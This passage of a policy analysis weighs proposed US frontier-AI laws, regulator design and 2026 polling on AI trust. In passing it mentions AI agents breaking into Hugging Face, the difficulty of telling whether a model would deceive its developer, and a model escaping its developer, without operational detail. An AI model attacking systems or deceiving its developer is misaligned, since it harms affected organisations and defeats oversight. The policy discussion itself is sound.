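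A pause could also protect today's leading companies from competition, since they could keep selling their strong models while newcomers waited for permission to build better ones. Supporters can answer that a race to superintelligence would concentrate far more power in whichever company or government won it. That answer works only if the ban also binds governments, including their armed forces and intelligence agencies. FRONTIER would not do this, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

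### A department for AI

The Sanders and Casar bill would create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to monitor frontier models throughout their life cycles, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and approve advanced systems before deployment. Amodei prefers a specialised agency like the one that certifies aircraft, while FRONTIER puts an Under Secretary inside the Commerce Department.

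Commerce's job is to promote American business, so it has a conflict of interest that a separate agency would avoid. Congress faced the same problem with nuclear power. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted reactors and regulated their safety until 1974, when Congress split it and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A separate agency could also pay for scarce specialists and concentrate on one subject. Commerce's advantage is that it already runs the federal centre that tests AI models, and the June draft would have given that centre $100 million a year.

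The objection about concentrated power is strongest here. A department that approves every advanced model could favour the president's friends, and the president can normally dismiss its secretary. A commission with fixed terms and members from both parties would be harder to capture, though recent presidents have also challenged that kind of independence. FRONTIER's Under Secretary would have even less protection, because the Secretary of Commerce appoints them and makes the final decision on emergency orders.

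A new body also takes time to start. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. Because the Sanders and Casar bill pauses advanced AI until the department is running and has rules, a delay like that would extend the pause for years. Companies usually gain when a regulator opens late, but under this bill they would lobby for it to open, and perhaps for rules simple enough to finish quickly.

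## Public trust and whether regulators act

Legislators are more likely to pass these bills if they think voters care about them. Advocates often expect an incident to frighten people, voters to demand a law, and the law to restore trust. But most Americans thought AI was moving too fast well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the break-in had no measurable effect on that view in the first week. Anger about AI data centres helped Democrats win Congress in November, but they lack the votes to override a president who opposes regulation. Experiments suggest that openness sometimes raises trust and sometimes lowers it.

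### Distrust of AI, of companies and of government

Pollsters have asked people whether they trust chatbots' answers, whether they trust the companies that make chatbots, and whether they think officials could control either. A person can trust the answers and still doubt both the companies and the officials' ability to control them or their chatbots.

In July 2026, 73% of Americans told YouGov (2026) that they did not trust AI to make ethical decisions, and 11% said they did. Distrust was lower when YouGov asked a more general question in February, with 58% trusting AI not much or not at all and 35% trusting it at least a fair amount.

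In May 2025, Gallup (2025) and Bentley University asked 3,007 adults whether they trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. Of these, 31% trusted businesses a lot or to some extent, up from 21% in 2023, while 28% did not trust them at all. The share with no trust rose to 31% in the 2026 survey, according to Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*. If Gallup ran the survey in May again, this small rise came before the break-in. The question covers every business that uses AI, including banks and supermarkets, so it only roughly measures trust in frontier developers.

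Americans trust the government on AI no more than they trust companies. A Pew survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026 found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly (The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026)). Most Americans still want regulation, which is compatible with this distrust because someone can want a rule and expect officials to write or enforce it badly.

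Confidence in the regulator also seems to depend on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. The most likely reason is that a Republican now runs the government.

### Opinion before and after the break-in

YouGov's polls come closest to measuring the effect of the break-in, which requires asking similar people the same question before and after it. Its poll of 29 May to 1 June, with 1,604 respondents, found that 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly. Its poll of 25 to 27 July, with 1,559 respondents, began four days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in and found 63%. YouGov reported both results in the same words. With samples of this size, a change smaller than about five points could easily be chance, so the polls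 show no effect.

Republicans moved the other way, from 66% to 56%. A frightening incident is unlikely to have reassured them, and party subgroups are small enough that a swing of this size could be chance.

The July poll measures only the immediate reaction. Many respondents had probably not heard of the attack, and METR did not publish its count of about 700 attacking agents until a month later. The question also doesn't capture people who already thought AI was moving too fast and became more worried. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that by September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks very serious. By then, Jacob Coxon had resigned and Amodei had called for a slower pace, so any rise in concern can't be attributed to the attack alone.

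Two other surveys suggest stronger feelings, though neither can isolate the effect of July's events. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. In an October poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for many lost jobs and 33% for human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The fear of hacking is consistent with the summer's incidents, but showing that it had grown would require answers to the same question from before July.

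Comparing polls with different wording can create a trend that isn't there. In early May, YouGov found that 71% thought AI development was moving too fast, and the other answers brought the total to 100%. Three weeks later, 12% of responses to YouGov's "too quickly" question fell outside its three main answers. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) also counted people who weren't sure. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the September poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey organisation.

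| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 5,119 | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | Not given | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 | 65% | 22% | 1% |
| YouGov, 25–27 July | 1,559 | 63% | 24% | 2% |
| AP-NORC (Labow), 24–28 September | 2,140 | 64% | About 25% | 8% |

Roughly two-thirds of Americans probably held this view all year. Comparing early May with late July would suggest that the break-in made 8% of Americans more relaxed, which is less believable.

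### Two figures that advocates quote

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports on a Gallup survey carried out with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. The survey found that 80% of American adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted to "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred to develop it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Wiblin gives similar figures for support in *The Congress that could decide AI*.

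Public Citizen dates the Gallup survey to September 2025, ten months before the break-in, so it can't show how people reacted to the break-in. Its wording also favoured rules. "Maintain" suggests that adequate rules already exist, and data security is popular even with people who have no view on frontier models. Gallup did not ask which rules to keep. When Rutgers asked people to choose between strict regulation because of AI's risks and minimal regulation to promote innovation, 59% chose strict regulation and 25% chose minimal. That is still a clear majority for strict regulation, but the opposition is nearly three times as large as in the Gallup survey.

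Wiblin's other figure, that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, is harder to trace. In both Pew's February survey and YouGov's July poll, 2% said too slowly, but 63% said too quickly. The 67% in Pew's survey is the share with little confidence in the government as a regulator. The four-point difference hardly affects Wiblin's argument that voters want more caution than the president does.

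Opponents of regulation can also cite these same voters' views. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults, found that most wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it, partly because they thought the country had to develop it faster than China. These results offer little support for the ban that Sanders and Casar propose, and more for audits or a limit on the speed of AI development.

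### Why a popular rule can still fail

Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, compared polls on 1,779 proposed policy changes with what the federal government later did. Changes that about 80% of the public supported happened only about 43% of the time. At that rate, a new AI law with 80% support would be slightly more likely to fail than to pass. Gilens and Page also argue that average citizens have almost no influence of their own after accounting for rich people and organised interests. Critics point out that average and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, which leaves few cases for telling their influence apart.

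Other research finds that public opinion affects policy more when people care about the issue. Burstein (2003) reached this conclusion in *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy*, a review of earlier studies. In *The Democratic Deficit in the States*, Lax and Phillips (2012) found that, across 39 policies in the fifty US states, policy matched majority opinion only about half the time, but more often on prominent issues.

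A legislator can lose votes by backing an AI safety law that most voters support. In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 80,000 support the law and 20,000 oppose it. If 2% of the supporters and 15% of the opponents would change their vote over it, a legislator who backs the law gains 1,600 votes and loses 3,000. To break even, about 4% of supporters would have to change their vote over it. A poll that asked only whether people supported the law would show 80% support whether that share was 2% or 4%.

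Gun control in the United States shows that a measure with broad public support can fail to become law. In April 2013 about nine in ten Americans told pollsters they favoured wider background checks for gun buyers, but the Senate bill won only 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Opponents of gun control were fewer, but they were more likely to vote on that issue alone.

### Polls and the veto of SB 1047

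In several polls, most voters supported California's SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the attorney general sue over serious harm.

In its polls, the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, told Californians that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. Support rose from 59% in July 2024 to 70% in late August. In its own poll, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told voters that it would create a new state agency, threaten small start-ups with fines of tens of millions of dollars, and might drive jobs out of the state. Of those voters,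 28% supported the bill and 46% opposed it.

The gap between 70% and 28% mostly reflects what the pollsters told people, since few respondents could have known much about the bill beforehand. The Chamber's question was more slanted, because it included arguments against the bill and none in favour. Neither poll measured whether anyone would vote against Newsom over his decision. He had little reason to fear that many would, and the companies that opposed the bill employed thousands of Californians.

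In his message vetoing California's SB 1047, Governor Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller ones. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has no audit or shutdown requirement. Public support may have made him want to sign an AI law, but the companies' objections seem to have had more influence on what it contained.

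### What the midterms changed

AI was more prominent by November 2026, mainly because of data centres, the warehouses of computers that companies use to train and run models. They raise fears about electricity bills, jobs and local land. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took hard lines against data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans. The year before, Texas Governor Greg Abbott had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development". He later announced a stop to new data centre permits but still lost the election.

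Voters also decided directly on local measures to restrict data centres. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports one count of 41 such measures in ten states, with voters siding against the industry on all but one. These measures may slow frontier AI without any AI law, since training needs computing power. But a moratorium in one county does not make a model safer, and companies can build elsewhere.

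In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). Free Press Journal and Lau and colleagues say the question asked about AI and data centres together. Either way, the 56% includes people who were worried about their electricity bills and had no opinion on whether a model might escape its developer.

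Other issues mattered more than AI. Roughly nine in ten voters told CBS News (2026) that government corruption was a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When asked to choose a single issue, voters most often chose the economy, followed by the state of democracy. Wiblin himself ranks AI perhaps fourth or fifth among the causes of the result. But in the hypothetical district, supporting an AI law was worthwhile once a few per cent of voters would switch over it, and AI may well have swayed that many voters in close races.

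### From a majority to a law

According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, because a minority can otherwise block them indefinitely by filibuster, so four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Wiblin thinks this is probably achievable for an AI bill, and points to Republican senators such as Josh Hawley who already want one.

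President Trump's veto is a much higher barrier. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need at least 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 67% of adults disapprove of how Trump handles AI, but he can't run for president again, so unpopularity hurts him less than it hurts legislators.

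Members of Congress also compete with one another. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their authority. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI.

The election made one bill more ambitious and possibly harder to pass. Lori Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would displace only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, which removes a main objection to the July text. But Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author, has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. Democrats like the new version better, but it may lose the Republican votes it needs to overcome a filibuster or a veto.

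Industry money remains an obstacle to regulation, though it achieved less in the November 2026 midterms than its donors hoped. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that pro-AI groups struggled to turn spending into victories. Anthropic, by contrast, had given $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. Long after an election, companies can still lobby over the details of a bill, which few voters follow.

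Wiblin suggests several ways around the veto. Congress could attach AI provisions to the annual defence bill, which a president is reluctant to reject, and could use it to fund CAISI, the federal centre that tests models. The Senate can refuse to confirm officials, and both chambers can demand answers under oath. States may act sooner than Congress. Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and won the attorney general's office in five more states, including Texas, so more states could investigate developers, as California has.

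### Whether rules and openness restore trust

In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 17,000 people in 17 countries, and three-quarters said they would be more willing to trust AI systems if mechanisms such as independent review were in place. But the question was about imagined safeguards, so the answers don't show how people would react to real ones.

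Experiments provide somewhat better evidence. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) showed 302 people descriptions of AI systems with and without a label certifying that an auditor had approved them. The label increased people's trust and their willingness to use the systems, especially where a mistake would be serious. This is encouraging for supporters of audits, but the participants could not examine the audit, so a careless auditor's label would presumably have increased trust just as much.

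More information does not always increase trust. In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students in an online course where an algorithm adjusted the grades they gave one another. Students whose grades were lower than they expected trusted the system less, unless they read a short explanation of how it worked. But when they saw the underlying grades as well, the benefit of the explanation disappeared. In *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013) tested government openness in the Netherlands and South Korea and found that its effect on trust was weak and sometimes negative.

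These tests were small or artificial, and none concerned a frontier developer, but they cast doubt on whether publishing hundreds of pages about a model will reassure the public. A candid report may well reduce trust. Readers of OpenAI's technical report learned of the missed warnings, and it would have been reasonable for them to trust the company less afterwards.

Restaurants are a better test of how people respond to simple information. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post their latest letter grade for hygiene in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that diners began to favour cleaner restaurants, inspection scores rose, and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the health data and attributed the apparent fall in admissions to a salmonella outbreak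 that had raised them before grading began. The grades therefore seem to have changed where people ate, but may not have improved their health.

### O'Neill's case for trustworthiness

In *A Question of Trust* (2002), a series of BBC lectures, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people should aim to trust those who deserve it and distrust those who don't. Someone deserves trust in a particular matter if they are honest, competent and reliable in it. O'Neill thinks asking how to raise trust is a mistake.

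If five of ten AI companies keep their safety promises, a customer who trusts all ten is right about five, and so is a customer who trusts none. A third customer, who has reliable evidence about each company, trusts only those five and is right about all ten. A survey would record 100% trust for the first customer and 50% for the third, though the third is much better protected. A disclosure law that worked by leading people to stop trusting careless companies would therefore lower average trust.

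O'Neill argues that transparency alone can't build trust. It ends secrecy, but deception is what damages trust, and a company can deceive people with documents it publishes. Companies that know outsiders will read everything may write more evasively, and may also release so much material that nobody can find the important parts. People need information they can check, or an honest and competent person who has checked it for them.

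She also doubts that polls measure trust well, because people often keep relying on institutions they claim to distrust. For example, about half of Americans use chatbots, according to Pew, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that trust in AI remained low while use increased. But using a chatbot to draft an email doesn't require much confidence in the company's safeguards against biological weapons, so low trust and heavy use may both be reasonable.

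In O'Neill's terms, SB 53 is weak because it doesn't appoint anyone to check what companies publish. Independent evaluators with access to a model could do this, and the public seems ready to believe them. In the Gallup survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while 48% wanted the government to test them and 37% wanted each company to test its own.

The evaluator must deserve trust too. Competence is one of O'Neill's requirements for trustworthiness, and even an honest evaluator can't yet reliably tell whether a model would deceive its developer. An evaluator that admitted this would be more trustworthy than one that confidently certified models, but the confident one would probably reassure more people.

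O'Neill's argument also leaves governments with a practical problem. A regulator that deserves trust but doesn't have it will struggle to persuade the public to follow its warnings or legislators to fund it. Trustworthiness should come first, but officials still have to show it in ways that people without technical training can recognise.

### When the regulator fails or takes sides

A regulator that fails can damage public trust more than having no regulator, because people relax their own caution when an official body approves something. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei takes as a model for AI, had let Boeing's employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months and killed 346 people. After the second crash, in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Foreign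 regulators had normally followed the FAA's judgement, but European officials now insisted on their own review before letting the aircraft fly again. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests could lose its authority in the same way.

When a regulator takes sides, one party's supporters stop believing it even when it is right. The share of Americans who rated the work of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as excellent or good fell from 64% in 2019 to 40% in 2021. The agency made real mistakes during the pandemic, but politicians also attacked and overruled it, and the figures don't show how much each contributed to the fall.

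An American AI regulator would face distrust from the start. Critics already suspected that the June export order against Anthropic was retaliation, and 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well. If a president's allies ran the agency, the president's opponents might dismiss a justified order to stop a model, and supporters might accept an unjustified approval. Publishing the evidence for each decision would help, because specialists from both parties could check it, but the public would still have to trust officials about any evidence too dangerous to publish.
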